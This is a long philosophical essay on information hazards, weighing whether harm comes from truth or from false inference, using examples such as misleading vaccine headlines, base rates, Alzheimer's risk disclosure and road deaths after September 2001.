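Truth matters for a different reason in the case of the woman who doesn't want to know about her parents. She wants to avoid knowing, and nobody can know something false, so the harm depends on truth even though no plan has to succeed. If she only wanted to avoid unpleasant thoughts, a false story would be as bad for her as a true one.

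A bluffing blackmailer can frighten his victim into paying, so whether he really has letters to publish matters only if she refuses. In the game of chicken, a false belief can be worse than a true one. Suppose the blindfolded driver's opponent wrongly thinks his blindfold has slipped. She keeps going because she expects him to swerve, but he can't see when to do it, and they crash. If she had been right, he would have swerved and only lost the game.

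Cases of persecution involve both the victim's beliefs and the persecutor's, which are easy to confuse. Bostrom writes that in the European witch hunts, a woman's "alleged" knowledge of the occult or of birth control may have put her at greater risk of an accusation. That risk depended on her accusers believing she had such knowledge, whether or not she did. The same is true in an example of Williamson's that Magnus and Cohen discuss. A celebrity murders someone in front of witnesses, then hunts down those who know she did it, because their evidence would stand up in court. If she is wrong about what one of them knows, he still dies, although killing him does nothing to protect her.

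A false rumour about bribery can also become true because people believe it, as the rumour about Merton's bank did. Believing a false football result doesn't change the match, so the fan will eventually notice that the team he expected to lose is winning. He may enjoy the surprise, but by then he has watched most of the match without suspense.

In the last four rows, false messages cause the same harm in the same way, although Bostrom's definition excludes them. The term "information hazard" therefore doesn't imply that the truth of the information contributed to the harm.

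### Beliefs that are nearly true

Many useful beliefs are slightly wrong. Ed's code, 4719, failed because the correct one was 4716. But suppose he guesses that the owner has changed a single digit. Each of the four digits has nine alternatives, so he has 36 codes to try. At ten seconds each, that takes at most six minutes. If he had no code at all, he would have 10,000 to try, which could take more than 27 hours. His false belief is therefore almost as useful as a true one.

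Ed's belief would be much less useful if the keypad locked after five wrong attempts. He has already used one, so his chance of finding the code with the other four would be only 4 in 36. How close a belief has to be to the truth depends on what someone wants to do with it and on how many mistakes the situation allows. Wrenn allows for this by saying that people's actions tend to succeed when their beliefs are true "or nearly enough". Bostrom's definition is less flexible and, read strictly, excludes a weapon design with one wrong measurement, even if any competent engineer would notice the mistake and correct it.

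A strict rule might be saved by finding a true proposition near the false one, but the true one helps only someone who goes on believing it after the details turn out to be wrong. A burglar who believes that the money is in the top drawer also believes that it is somewhere in the chest of drawers. If it is in the second drawer, this more general belief is true and leads him to the money, provided he keeps looking. Williamson's burglar with the false tip also had a true general belief, that there was a diamond in the house, but he abandoned it when he found nothing under the bed.

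Errors can also cancel out. Wrenn, in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, points out that a false background belief may sometimes lead a person to better conclusions about how to get what she wants than a true one would. Suppose a burglar thinks that a family will be home at nine, but they are due at eight. He plans to leave just before nine, but his watch is an hour fast, so he gets out just in time with the money. If somebody had told him the truth about his watch and nothing else, he would still have been in the house when the family came home.

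## True statements that leave people with false beliefs

The truth about his watch would have harmed the burglar by accident, but a speaker can also use a true statement to mislead people deliberately. In an old story, a ship's captain records in the log that the mate was drunk. When it is the mate's turn to keep the log, he writes "the captain was sober today". The captain is sober every day, so the entry is true, but the ship's owners will conclude that he usually drinks.

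The philosopher Paul Grice called a suggestion like this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. It works because listeners assume the speaker is trying to be helpful. The owners reason that nobody would record a captain's sobriety if he were always sober, so the mate must have thought it unusual. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023) give a related example in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*. If someone asks who came to a party and hears "Amy and Bonnie", they will assume nobody else came, though the answer would still be true if ten other people had.

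The mate could have added "as he is every day" without contradicting himself, so the suggestion that the captain drinks is not part of what he wrote. The log entry is true, but the owners come to believe a separate, false proposition, and they act on that one if they sack the captain.

In Bostrom's scripture example, a true statement can mislead Bob even if the speaker isn't trying to deceive him. Bob, a believer, hears that his scripture commands him to drink sea water. The scripture does contain this command, but the truth misleads him because he already trusted the book mistakenly. Bostrom calls this an ideological hazard, a risk that information will lead someone astray by interacting with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge.

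True information can influence people's estimates even when they don't treat it as evidence. Experimenters spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the number of countries in Africa. Those who had seen a higher number tended to give a higher estimate, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. The usual explanation is that people start from whatever number is in their minds and adjust it too little. Bostrom says that the true information about the wheel made their estimates less accurate, but it could also make an estimate more accurate by luck. Africa has 54 countries, so someone who would have guessed 20 might do better after seeing the wheel stop at 60.

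### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much links on Facebook, including accurate but misleading stories, had reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated against Covid-19. A story has a large effect only if it is persuasive and widely seen, so they estimated persuasion and exposure separately.

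VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and reported before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated. Seeing one debunked item lowered their intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied substantially between items, and being false was not enough for an item to lower intentions.

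In the second experiment, 10,122 people did the same with 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. Other people rated each headline on how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which political party it favoured, and how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for health. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect on intentions. False headlines reduced intentions more, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for how harmful each headline made the vaccine seem. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality source also made no significant difference.

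The researchers then used people's ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine, all published in the first three months of 2021 and publicly shared more than 100 times. They weighted each prediction by the number of views the link had received from Facebook's roughly 233 million US users.

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged | Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines |
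|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of a single view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions per user | 0.05 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged links therefore had about 46 times the estimated effect. A rough calculation shows why the figure for flagged links is so low. They received about one view for every 27 users, so if each view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the average fall would be

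1.5 × 8.7/233 ≈ 0.06 points.

One unflagged story, from the Chicago Tribune, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but more than 90 per cent of people browsing social media read nothing beyond the headline. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of 35 million public posts in which users had shared 75 per cent of news links without clicking on them.

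### What the Facebook estimate leaves uncertain

The 46-fold difference in damage is between unflagged and flagged links, not between true and false stories, although the news service CIDRAP headed its report *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. The unflagged links may not have been verified, and fact-checkers flagged some links as out of context or as a mixture of true and false. Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, so their small audience was partly a result of the flagging. The data also left out photos, videos and posts without links, where the balance between accurate and false material may have been different.

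The outcome was a predicted intention to get vaccinated, and nobody observed whether the Facebook users who saw these headlines did so. Allen and colleagues made an exploratory estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. Since 2.3 per cent of 233 million is about 5.4 million, they seem to have allowed for many people not acting on their intentions.

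Two other sources suggest caution about inferring behaviour from intentions. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 49 per cent of studies found that health misinformation had a bad effect on beliefs, attitudes or intentions, but few measured what people did. *The difference between COVID-19 vaccine intent and uptake* (2025) compares vaccination intentions in 46 countries in 2020 with later vaccination rates. In countries with high exposure to misinformation, more people got vaccinated than had intended to, and in countries with low exposure, fewer did. The comparison shows that stated intentions can be a poor guide to uptake, but it can't show the effect of misinformation, because countries differ in many other ways, including how much vaccine they could get.

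The experiments also didn't establish that readers formed false beliefs. Someone who read about the doctor may have inferred that the vaccine killed him, or may just have felt uneasy. A fall in intentions to vaccinate isn't always a mistake. A true report that a factory had contaminated a batch of vaccine would rightly make people less willing to have it.

### Replies and later work

In *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024) welcomed the study for showing how much misleading content matters compared with outright falsehood. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people discuss fake news, is more doubtful about the method. It recommends studying what audiences do with stories in their social setting, instead of measuring the one-way effect of a single item on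 an isolated person.

Goel and colleagues studied who shares accurate stories and what else those people share, using tweets from May 2018 to November 2021 by a panel of Americans whom they had matched to voter records. They picked out mainstream articles that tended to be shared by users who also shared articles from outlets that regularly publish false content. They then used software to extract simple narratives from the texts, such as "vaccinated people spread virus". The mainstream articles they had picked out contained an average of 0.94 narratives that also occurred in false or unreliable content, compared with 0.58 in other articles from the same outlets. The difference persisted when the researchers allowed for the political leanings of each article's audience.

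This is consistent with people using accurate reporting to support misleading claims, but it doesn't show that anyone was misled. The individual cases are more persuasive. The Hill ran the headline "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". As with Amy and Bonnie, readers could take this to mean that vaccinated people were the only ones spreading it, or at least the main ones. The article said only that vaccinated people might still be able to catch and transmit the virus. In 2020, people who had shared false stories about voter fraud also circulated a 2012 New York Times article about faulty postal ballots. The date is easy to miss, and readers who missed it could think that an accurate report from 2012 was about the 2020 election.

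An earlier experiment found that a worrying story had no detectable effect by itself. Kuru, Stecula and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, showed 2,345 Americans one of six videos during a measles outbreak in 2019. In one, a mother said her son had severe side effects from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and she wouldn't vaccinate her second child. People who saw this video were no more worried about the vaccine than people who saw one about aspirin. But each group had only about 390 people, too few to reliably detect an effect of a percentage point or two. People had also known about the measles vaccine for decades, so one story may have mattered less than it would for a new vaccine.

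Researchers have also tested a statement whose truth is disputed. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its website to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 2,900 American adults. Those who read the new statement considered vaccines riskier and were less inclined to get vaccinated than those who read the older statement that studies had found no link.

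Read very strictly, the sentence about what studies have not ruled out is true of almost any suspected cause, because no study can exclude an extremely small effect. But people don't usually say that a possibility remains open unless they think it deserves to be taken seriously. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) calls the claim that a link cannot be ruled out false, and notes that scientists have agreed for decades that vaccines do not cause autism. So people may disagree about whether the statement is false or merely misleading because they interpret "ruled out" differently. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the participants also read that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the sentence about what studies had not ruled out.

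### Deaths in any two weeks

Accurate reports often mislead by leaving out the base rate, which is how common something is in general. The figures in the next examples are invented and can't show what caused any reported death.

Suppose that 10 million people have a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,000. The number who die in any two weeks is about

10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 14/365 ≈ 384.

If all of them had a vaccine that didn't affect their risk of death, about 384 would still die in the next two weeks. A newspaper could truthfully report that each of these people died within two weeks of vaccination. About 384 would also have died without the vaccine, but no headline would have mentioned that they were unvaccinated.

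Suppose the vaccine kills one person in a million. There will be 10 extra deaths, making 394, and the chance that the vaccine caused a randomly chosen one of them is 10/394, or about 2.5 per cent. The ordinary number of deaths in a fortnight varies by about 20 through chance alone, so the extra 10 would be hard to notice. A report of one death should therefore hardly change a reader's opinion of the vaccine, since there would be hundreds to report whether or not it was dangerous.

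More detail can reverse this conclusion. Suppose a rare blood disorder normally kills one of the 10 million people in any two weeks, and all 10 extra deaths are from this disorder. Eleven people now die of it, and the chance that the vaccine caused any one of these deaths is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In this case, someone who dismisses every report because people die all the time is also drawing a false conclusion from a true statement. Healthy young people also die much less often than average, so the overall death rate is the wrong one for judging a report about one of them.

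A missing base rate can also make an effective vaccine look useless. Goel and colleagues discuss a 2022 Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but most Americans had been vaccinated by then. If a vaccine cuts the risk of dying from a disease by 80 per cent and nine people in ten have had it, about 64 per cent of those who die will be vaccinated, assuming the two groups would otherwise face the same risk.

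| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 million | 1 million |
| Risk of dying from the disease | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Deaths | 900 | 500 |

Vaccinated people make up 64 per cent of the 1,400 deaths, but there would have been 5,000 deaths if nobody had been vaccinated. The newspaper later changed its headline to say that Covid was "no longer mainly a pandemic of the unvaccinated", but the new headline still left out how many people were vaccinated.

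A headline can mislead by leaving out how small a number is. Allen told Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) that the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots, mostly votes for Donald Trump, found in the trash. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### Malinformation and the charge of censorship

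In 2017 the researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan used the word "malinformation" for genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private matters public. They distinguished it from misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm, and disinformation, which is false and meant to harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later defined malinformation as material based on fact but used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. *Defining Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) notes that people often use such terms interchangeably. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko count misleading content as misinformation.

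The word "malinformation" covers two different kinds of harm. If someone publishes a woman's address so that her violent former husband can find her, the danger comes from his true belief about where she lives, and context won't protect her. A misleading headline about vaccines harms people who draw the wrong conclusion from it, which context might prevent. Bostrom's term "information hazard" is broader in one way, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm or take anything out of context.

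Critics say the label permits censorship. In 2023, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee objected that the agency's definition let the government decide what context a true statement needs. This objection is serious because every statement leaves something out, so an official can dismiss any embarrassing but true report as incomplete.

In the Scientific American essay *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand concede that people will almost never agree completely on what counts as misinformation. They also say that researchers who study misleading content are more open to charges of bias than those who study obvious falsehoods. A 2023 survey of 150 experts, reported by the Pulitzer Center, found that they don't agree on a definition either.

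Allen and Rand propose testing whether content is misleading by measuring how it affects people's beliefs, which would be better than guessing how readers will react. But researchers can't say that a headline made beliefs less accurate unless they know which beliefs are accurate, and in the most contested cases that is what people are arguing about. The proposal also leaves open what to do about a headline that is found to be misleading. Labeling it misleading or publishing a reply doesn't stop anyone from reading it. The charge of censorship is strongest when an authority uses the label to remove or hide true statements.

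### Whether the statement or the inference is to blame

Suppose a vaccine is safe and prevents a dangerous disease. Ana and Beth both see a true headline about someone who died within two weeks of getting the vaccine. Ana knows how many people die in any two weeks, so she gets vaccinated anyway. Beth doesn't know this, concludes that the vaccine is deadly, refuses it and catches the disease. They read the same headline but chose differently because of what they knew and inferred.

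Someone who holds that harm comes from ignorance and error can therefore blame the harm on Beth's false inference. The value-of-information theorem doesn't count against this view, since it applies only to people who respond to evidence correctly. A headline about an invented death would also have put Beth off the vaccine, so the harm did not require the headline to be true.

However, Beth would have been vaccinated if she hadn't seen the headline, so by the usual test of harm, publishing it harmed her. An editor who knew that most people read only headlines could have foreseen that some readers would react as she did. Her mistake doesn't excuse the editor any more than the owners' mistake excuses the mate, who wrote his entry to mislead them.

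These answers are compatible, because the harm required both the true statement and the false inference. The first answer explains why Ana was unharmed, and the second explains why a speaker can be responsible for what listeners wrongly conclude. How responsible he is depends on what he intended and could foresee. The mate meant to deceive, but the editor may only have been careless. A statistician who publishes a clear table may be blameless if someone else copies only one row.

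The headline's truth may still have contributed to the harm by helping the story reach Beth. If the death had been invented, fact-checkers might have flagged the story and Facebook might have shown it to fewer people.

Knowing the context doesn't protect everyone. The people who watched the wheel of fortune knew the number was irrelevant, but it influenced them anyway. Telling them the number of countries in Africa would have solved the problem, but telling them more about the wheel probably wouldn't. Bob might still drink the sea water after a doctor warned him, because he trusts his scripture more than he trusts doctors.

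### When adding information helps

Adding information works best when people are missing one fact, would believe it if they heard it, and hear it before they act. Adding "as he is every day" would have cleared the captain, and "nine ballots" would have fitted in the headline. The Chicago Tribune put the uncertainty about the doctor's death in the article, which most people who saw the headline on Facebook would never have read.

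In Kuru and colleagues' experiment, people who watched an expert explain the evidence on the measles vaccine thought it was less risky than people who watched the aspirin video did. The explanation seemed less effective on some measures when it followed the mother's story, but this result was inconsistent. Notes that users attach to misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter, may also help. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that these notes reduce the later spread of such posts by 61 per cent and increase the odds that the author deletes them by 94 per cent. However, people who see a post before its note appears and never return to the post won't see the note.

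People's decisions sometimes depend on something other than the facts they lack. Petrova (2026), in *Learning about the opposing party's vaccination rate influences health choices*, reports an experiment in which facts about infection rates, severity and side effects did not change people's intentions to get vaccinated. Their intentions did change when they were told how many people in the other political party had been vaccinated.

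## Whether the harm lies in the fact, in learning it or in fearing it

A true message can hurt someone who draws no false conclusion from it and has no decision left to make. In Bostrom's example, a dying mother's only son has been killed in a faraway war, and a letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives quickly, she will spend her last days in despair; otherwise she will die in peace.

### The mother and the letter

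The letter doesn't kill the son, so Bostrom distinguishes the risk that he will die from the risk that his mother will find out. Most parents would hear the news eventually, and a late letter would only postpone their grief. But this mother is about to die. If she has ten days left and the letter takes eleven, she will not grieve at all.

But she would then die mistaken about the person she cares about most, which some people would also count as a misfortune. To separate the loss, the grief and the mistake, suppose the son is alive but the army confuses him with another soldier and writes to the wrong mother.

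| | Has she lost her son? | Does she grieve? | Does she die mistaken about him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is dead and the letter arrives | Yes | Yes | No |
| He is dead and the letter is late | Yes | No | Yes |
| He is alive and the army writes by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| He is alive and nobody writes | No | No | No |

The mistaken letter makes her as miserable as the true one, so her distress depends on believing the news, not on whether her son is dead. How bad each row is for her depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes, so they count only the middle column. On their view, the late letter leaves the mother as well off as if her son were alive. This is hard to accept, though a hedonist can add that the son's death was terrible for him.

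Bostrom mentions some theories on which being ignorant of important facts about the things she cares about most is bad for a person, even if she is happy. On such a theory, the letter harms the mother in one respect and benefits her in another. Bostrom claims only that the news would be bad for her in one respect. He also gives practical reasons for telling her. For example, she may need to change her will, and hiding bad news could erode trust. If families always kept such news from the dying, a dying woman couldn't believe anyone who told her that her son was well.

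Even someone who values knowledge for its own sake might prefer the letter to arrive late. A few days of knowing something she can't use seems a small benefit compared with the despair it would bring. Knowing would matter more if she had years to live and spent them planning for her son's return.

### Betrayal that nobody discovers

The case of the mother who never hears of her son's death raises the more general question of whether something can be bad for a person who never learns of it. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) considers the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Taken literally, it implies that it is no misfortune for a man if his friends betray him, laugh at him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, as long as he never suffers as a result.

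Hedonists can say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn they have been betrayed. Nagel asks why they suffer. If betrayal is itself a misfortune, their suffering is easy to explain, because they have found out that something bad has happened to them. In a later version of the passage, quoted in Fischer's *Our Stories* (2009), Nagel adds that this also explains why the suffering is reasonable. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it is painful, it would be hard to say what they were upset about.

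A hedonist can reply that people want loyal friends, and that believing a wish has not come true can hurt even if its failure does them no other harm. A football fan is miserable when his team loses, but few people would say that the loss made his life worse in any other way. A convincing lie that his friends had betrayed him would also hurt the man just as much as a real betrayal. Nagel can accept this, since people are naturally upset when they wrongly believe they have suffered a misfortune.

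Nagel's argument is weaker for the mother than for the betrayed man. Her grief is reasonable, but she may be grieving for her son's sake, because his death was bad for him. Her grief therefore doesn't show that his death was also bad for her.

Another of Nagel's examples is harder for the hedonist. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all the desires he has left. Most people would call this a severe misfortune for the man himself. The pain of discovering the injury can't be what makes it a misfortune, because he will never understand what has happened to him. A hedonist could say that he has lost the pleasures of adult life, but that answer fails if he was a gloomy adult and is now cheerful. Nagel concludes that how fortunate a person is depends on his history, hopes and possibilities as well as on how he feels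 at the time. Some of his good or bad fortune can therefore happen outside his body and mind, or even after his death, as when people break a promise they made to him on his deathbed.

The disagreement affects how much harm a true statement does. Suppose a colleague tells the man what his friends have been saying. On the hedonist's account, the friends had done him no harm until then, unless their contempt had already hurt him in some other way, and the colleague's statement causes his suffering. On Nagel's account, he was already unfortunate, and the colleague has added distress but ended the deception. On both accounts the statement caused the distress, so Gendlin's remark that owning up to the truth doesn't make it worse applies at most to the betrayal.

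### A stranger who knows

If betrayal can harm a man who never finds out, perhaps what others know about a person can also harm her. Bostrom suggests that people may value their privacy highly and feel it is infringed when others know things they wanted to keep to themselves or share only with people close to them. Suppose a woman leaves a letter about an old love affair on a train. A stranger reads it, tells nobody and never meets her. She assumes a cleaner threw it away.

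If a stranger reads a woman's letter about her affair and this never affects her experience, a hedonist has to say that nothing bad has happened to her. Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants can disagree, because the woman wanted strangers not to know about the affair and one does. This harm, if it is one, requires the letter to be true. If the stranger had instead read a page from a novel she was writing, he might have believed that she had had the affair, but he wouldn't have known anything intimate about her.

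This is probably the closest a truth comes to harming someone without affecting her. But the proposition that she had an affair was true before the stranger picked up the letter, and her best friend has known it for years without harming her. If anything harms her, it is the stranger's knowledge of the affair.

Other features of such cases may explain why they seem bad. A man who steams open an envelope wrongs the woman who wrote the letter, whatever he finds inside, but he can wrong her without making her worse off. If he learns her secret, he might also reveal it. To remove both the wrong and the risk, suppose that the wind blows the letter into his hand and that he dies the same night. It is then much less obvious that she was harmed. Someone who counts every unsatisfied desire as a harm must still say that she was, and seriously so if she cared enough about her secret.

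### Telling people their risk of Alzheimer's disease

Bostrom can stipulate that the mother would despair. To find out how people really react to bad news they can do little about, researchers have told healthy volunteers about their risk of Alzheimer's disease. The ε4 version of the gene APOE increases the risk but doesn't make the disease certain.

Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer’s Disease*, report the REVEAL trial. They tested 162 healthy adults who had a parent with the disease and randomly chose 111 to learn their result. The other 51 saw only charts of the risk for people in general and for people with an affected relative. Over the following year, anxiety scores averaged 4.5 out of 63 among people who learned their result and 4.4 among those who didn't, and depression scores averaged 8.8 and 8.7 out of 60.

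The researchers also measured distress about the test itself, on a scale from 0 to 75. A score of 20 or more may indicate significant distress, and they treated a difference of 5 points as large enough to matter clinically.

| | Distress after 6 weeks | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned that they had ε4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned that they did not | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
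| Did not learn their result | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

Bad news seems to have had a small effect at six weeks, though the difference between people who learned that they had ε4 and people who learned nothing could easily be due to chance. The difference had disappeared by six months. Good news lowered distress by 4.7 points at six months compared with no news. These volunteers didn't have the peace that ignorance would have given the mother, because they already knew that they might develop their parent's disease. Some resented not getting their results, and 16 per cent of the people who weren't given results withdrew from the study, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

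People with ε4 were more likely than people without it to say that learning their result had affected them badly overall, but no less likely to say that they would take the test again. Thirteen people in the trial had scores that led the researchers to check on them, and all thirteen blamed events such as illness in the family, not the test.

These results apply to people who wanted to know and had counselling to help them understand the answer. The researchers excluded volunteers who were already very anxious or depressed. Of the 301 people who took part in a first telephone interview, 118 dropped out before giving blood, and they may have included those who most dreaded the result. With so few participants, the trial could also have missed a rare but severe reaction.

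### Memory scores of people who knew

Learning about a risk might harm people in ways that questions about their mood don't detect. Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance*, tested the memory of healthy people aged 52 to 89, about half of whom knew whether they had ε4. The participants heard two short stories containing 50 ideas in all, and half an hour later repeated as many as they could.

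| | Ideas recalled by people who didn't know their result | By people who knew |
|---|---|---|
| With ε4 | 28.1 | 17.7 |
| Without ε4 | 24.3 | 20.6 |

The gene alone can't explain the low score in the top right-hand cell, because people who had ε4 without knowing it did at least as well as people without it. Those who knew they had it also rated their memory lower on one of the scales. Lineweaver and colleagues suggest that these people may have expected to do badly and made less effort. If so, a false result would have had the same effect, just as randomly assigned genetic results affected the runners in Turnwald and colleagues' experiment.

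However, people who had received good news also recalled fewer ideas than people without ε4 who knew nothing, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Since good news shouldn't damage anyone's confidence, the informed groups may have had somewhat worse memories to begin with. One rough correction is to subtract the gap among people without ε4 from the gap among people with it:

(28.1 − 17.7) − (24.3 − 20.6) = 6.7 ideas.

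This is still a large effect, but people were not randomly assigned to learn their results. The uninformed group included 15 people who had refused to learn their results, and those who agreed may have been more worried about their memory. Only 23 people with ε4 in each group took the story test, and a test of memory for drawings showed no such difference.

A newer trial did assign people at random. Karlawish, Harkins and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of knowledge of β‐amyloid PET scan result*, scanned 315 people aged 65 to 80 for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain years before the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Of the 84 with high levels, 41 learned their result. Six weeks later, they scored 0.89 points lower than the others with high levels on four combined tests of memory and thinking, about a fifth of a standard deviation per test. After six months the difference was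 0.50 and no longer significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the effect had gone. Among Black participants the difference was much larger and still significant at six months, while other participants showed no significant effect. People who learned that their levels weren't high did no better or worse than those who learned nothing.

In *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*, Hartz, Jackson and colleagues (2026) compared people who received their results within weeks with people who had to wait a year. Changes in depression, thinking and memory did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among people with high amyloid, the difference in depression was 0.7 points, while a clinically significant change would be more than 4. But the researchers measured them only once a year, so they could easily have missed a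 dip after six weeks like the one Karlawish and colleagues found. The two trials are compatible if learning a bad result lowers people's scores for a few months at most.

The largest recent study shows that worse news distresses people more at first. In *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (2026), Grill, Raman and colleagues used the same distress scale as the REVEAL trial with people who had learned their amyloid level and APOE genotype one to three days earlier. Among the 3,414 participants, average scores ranged from about 5 in the groups with the best news to 14.1 for people with high amyloid and two copies of ε4. Even the highest average was below the level that would worry a doctor. All the participants learned their amyloid result, so the study can't show how distressed they would have been without it. People who received worse results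 were already slightly more concerned about Alzheimer's beforehand, perhaps because more of them had relatives with it.

Most of this evidence comes from research volunteers. Earlier studies had followed people for at most 18 months, according to *Long-term impact of disclosing amyloid PET results*. *Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline* describes a clinic in Monza, Italy, that told people the results of a blood test for the disease. Those who tested positive had a median distress score of 11.5 on a revised version of the scale, below the threshold of 33 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

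Good news can also have disadvantages. In *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants*, people became less motivated to adopt a healthier lifestyle after learning their amyloid result, whether it was good or bad. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in anxiety and depression levels and meat intake*, found that young men in Korea who learned that they had a low genetic risk of obesity and unhealthy blood fats were eating about 49 grams more meat a day three months later. This suggests that people can act on relief as well as on fear, although the group included only 16 men and the extra meat may not have harmed them.

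### A scan and an operation

The volunteers with ε4 could do little about their result. Fear may be more dangerous when a person can act on it. Suppose a scan shows that a woman has a weak blood vessel in her brain, with a 0.5 per cent chance of bursting each year. An operation would remove that danger, but it kills one patient in ten. These figures are invented, and real risks vary widely between patients.

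If she waits 20 years, the chance that the vessel bursts is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

This is almost the same as the risk of the operation, but a burst vessel isn't always fatal. Death from the operation would also come this week, whereas death from waiting would probably come years from now. The table assumes that she would otherwise live for exactly 20 years.

| | Chance that it kills her | Average loss of life |
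|---|---|---|
| She has the operation | 10% | 2 years |
| She waits, and a burst vessel is always fatal | 9.5% | About 1 year |
| She waits, and a burst vessel is fatal half the time | 4.8% | About 6 months |

So she will probably live longer if she waits, though a young woman with 60 years ahead of her might reasonably decide otherwise. A burst vessel could also leave her disabled rather than kill her, which the table doesn't include.

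Now suppose that she understands all this and still can't stop thinking about the vessel. Like Gendler's visitors on the glass walkway, she is afraid of something she thinks is very unlikely to happen. Every headache terrifies her, and she has the operation to end the fear. If she dies during surgery, she will have died without holding a false belief about her condition or the odds. The weak vessel won't have killed her, since it never burst. If the hospital had mixed up two scans and her blood vessels were healthy, she would have felt the same fear and taken the same risk.

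Her decision may still be right, because the operation would end a fear that makes her life worse. If a burst vessel is fatal half the time, waiting gives her about 19.5 years on average and the operation gives her 18. The operation is the better choice if fear would reduce the value of every year she waits by more than about 8 per cent. People are bad at judging in advance how much fear will affect them, because they decide while they are most afraid. If her fear would fade within a few months, as the small rise in distress did in the REVEAL trial, she would be risking her life to avoid a few bad months.

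A doctor who wants to protect her has several options other than hiding the result. He could explain the risk over 20 years instead of showing her an alarming picture, treat her anxiety directly, or suggest that she wait six months before deciding. He might also have advised her not to have the scan without a good reason. Without it, her risk from the vessel would have been the same, but she would have avoided the fear and the operation.

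### Road deaths after September 2001

Fear may have had a similar effect on a whole country. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that the number of fatal crashes was above the average for earlier years in each of the twelve months after the attacks. He estimated that about 1,500 people died on the road because they had tried to avoid the risk of flying, roughly six times the number who died on board the four planes.

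The reports that frightened people were true, but error may explain some of the harm, since many of the drivers probably overestimated the danger of another hijacking or forgot the danger of the roads. Others may have known that flying was safer and still been too afraid to fly. Figures for road deaths can't show what the drivers believed. It was also not foolish to fear another attack in the autumn of 2001, when nobody knew whether the hijackers had accomplices.

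The estimate is open to dispute because it depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Su and colleagues found no sign that Americans in general had driven more than existing trends would predict. But in the Northeast, the region closest to the attacks on New York, they found more fatal crashes and more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse rather than drive more. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* (2012) that driving had increased more in some states than in others, and that road deaths had risen most where driving had.

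If Su and colleagues are right, avoiding planes killed far fewer people than Gigerenzer thought, but distress about the attacks still killed some. The difference matters for prevention because reminding people how safe flying is might have helped those who drove because they were afraid of planes, but it would not have helped people who drank because of what they had seen on television.

### Fear of finding out

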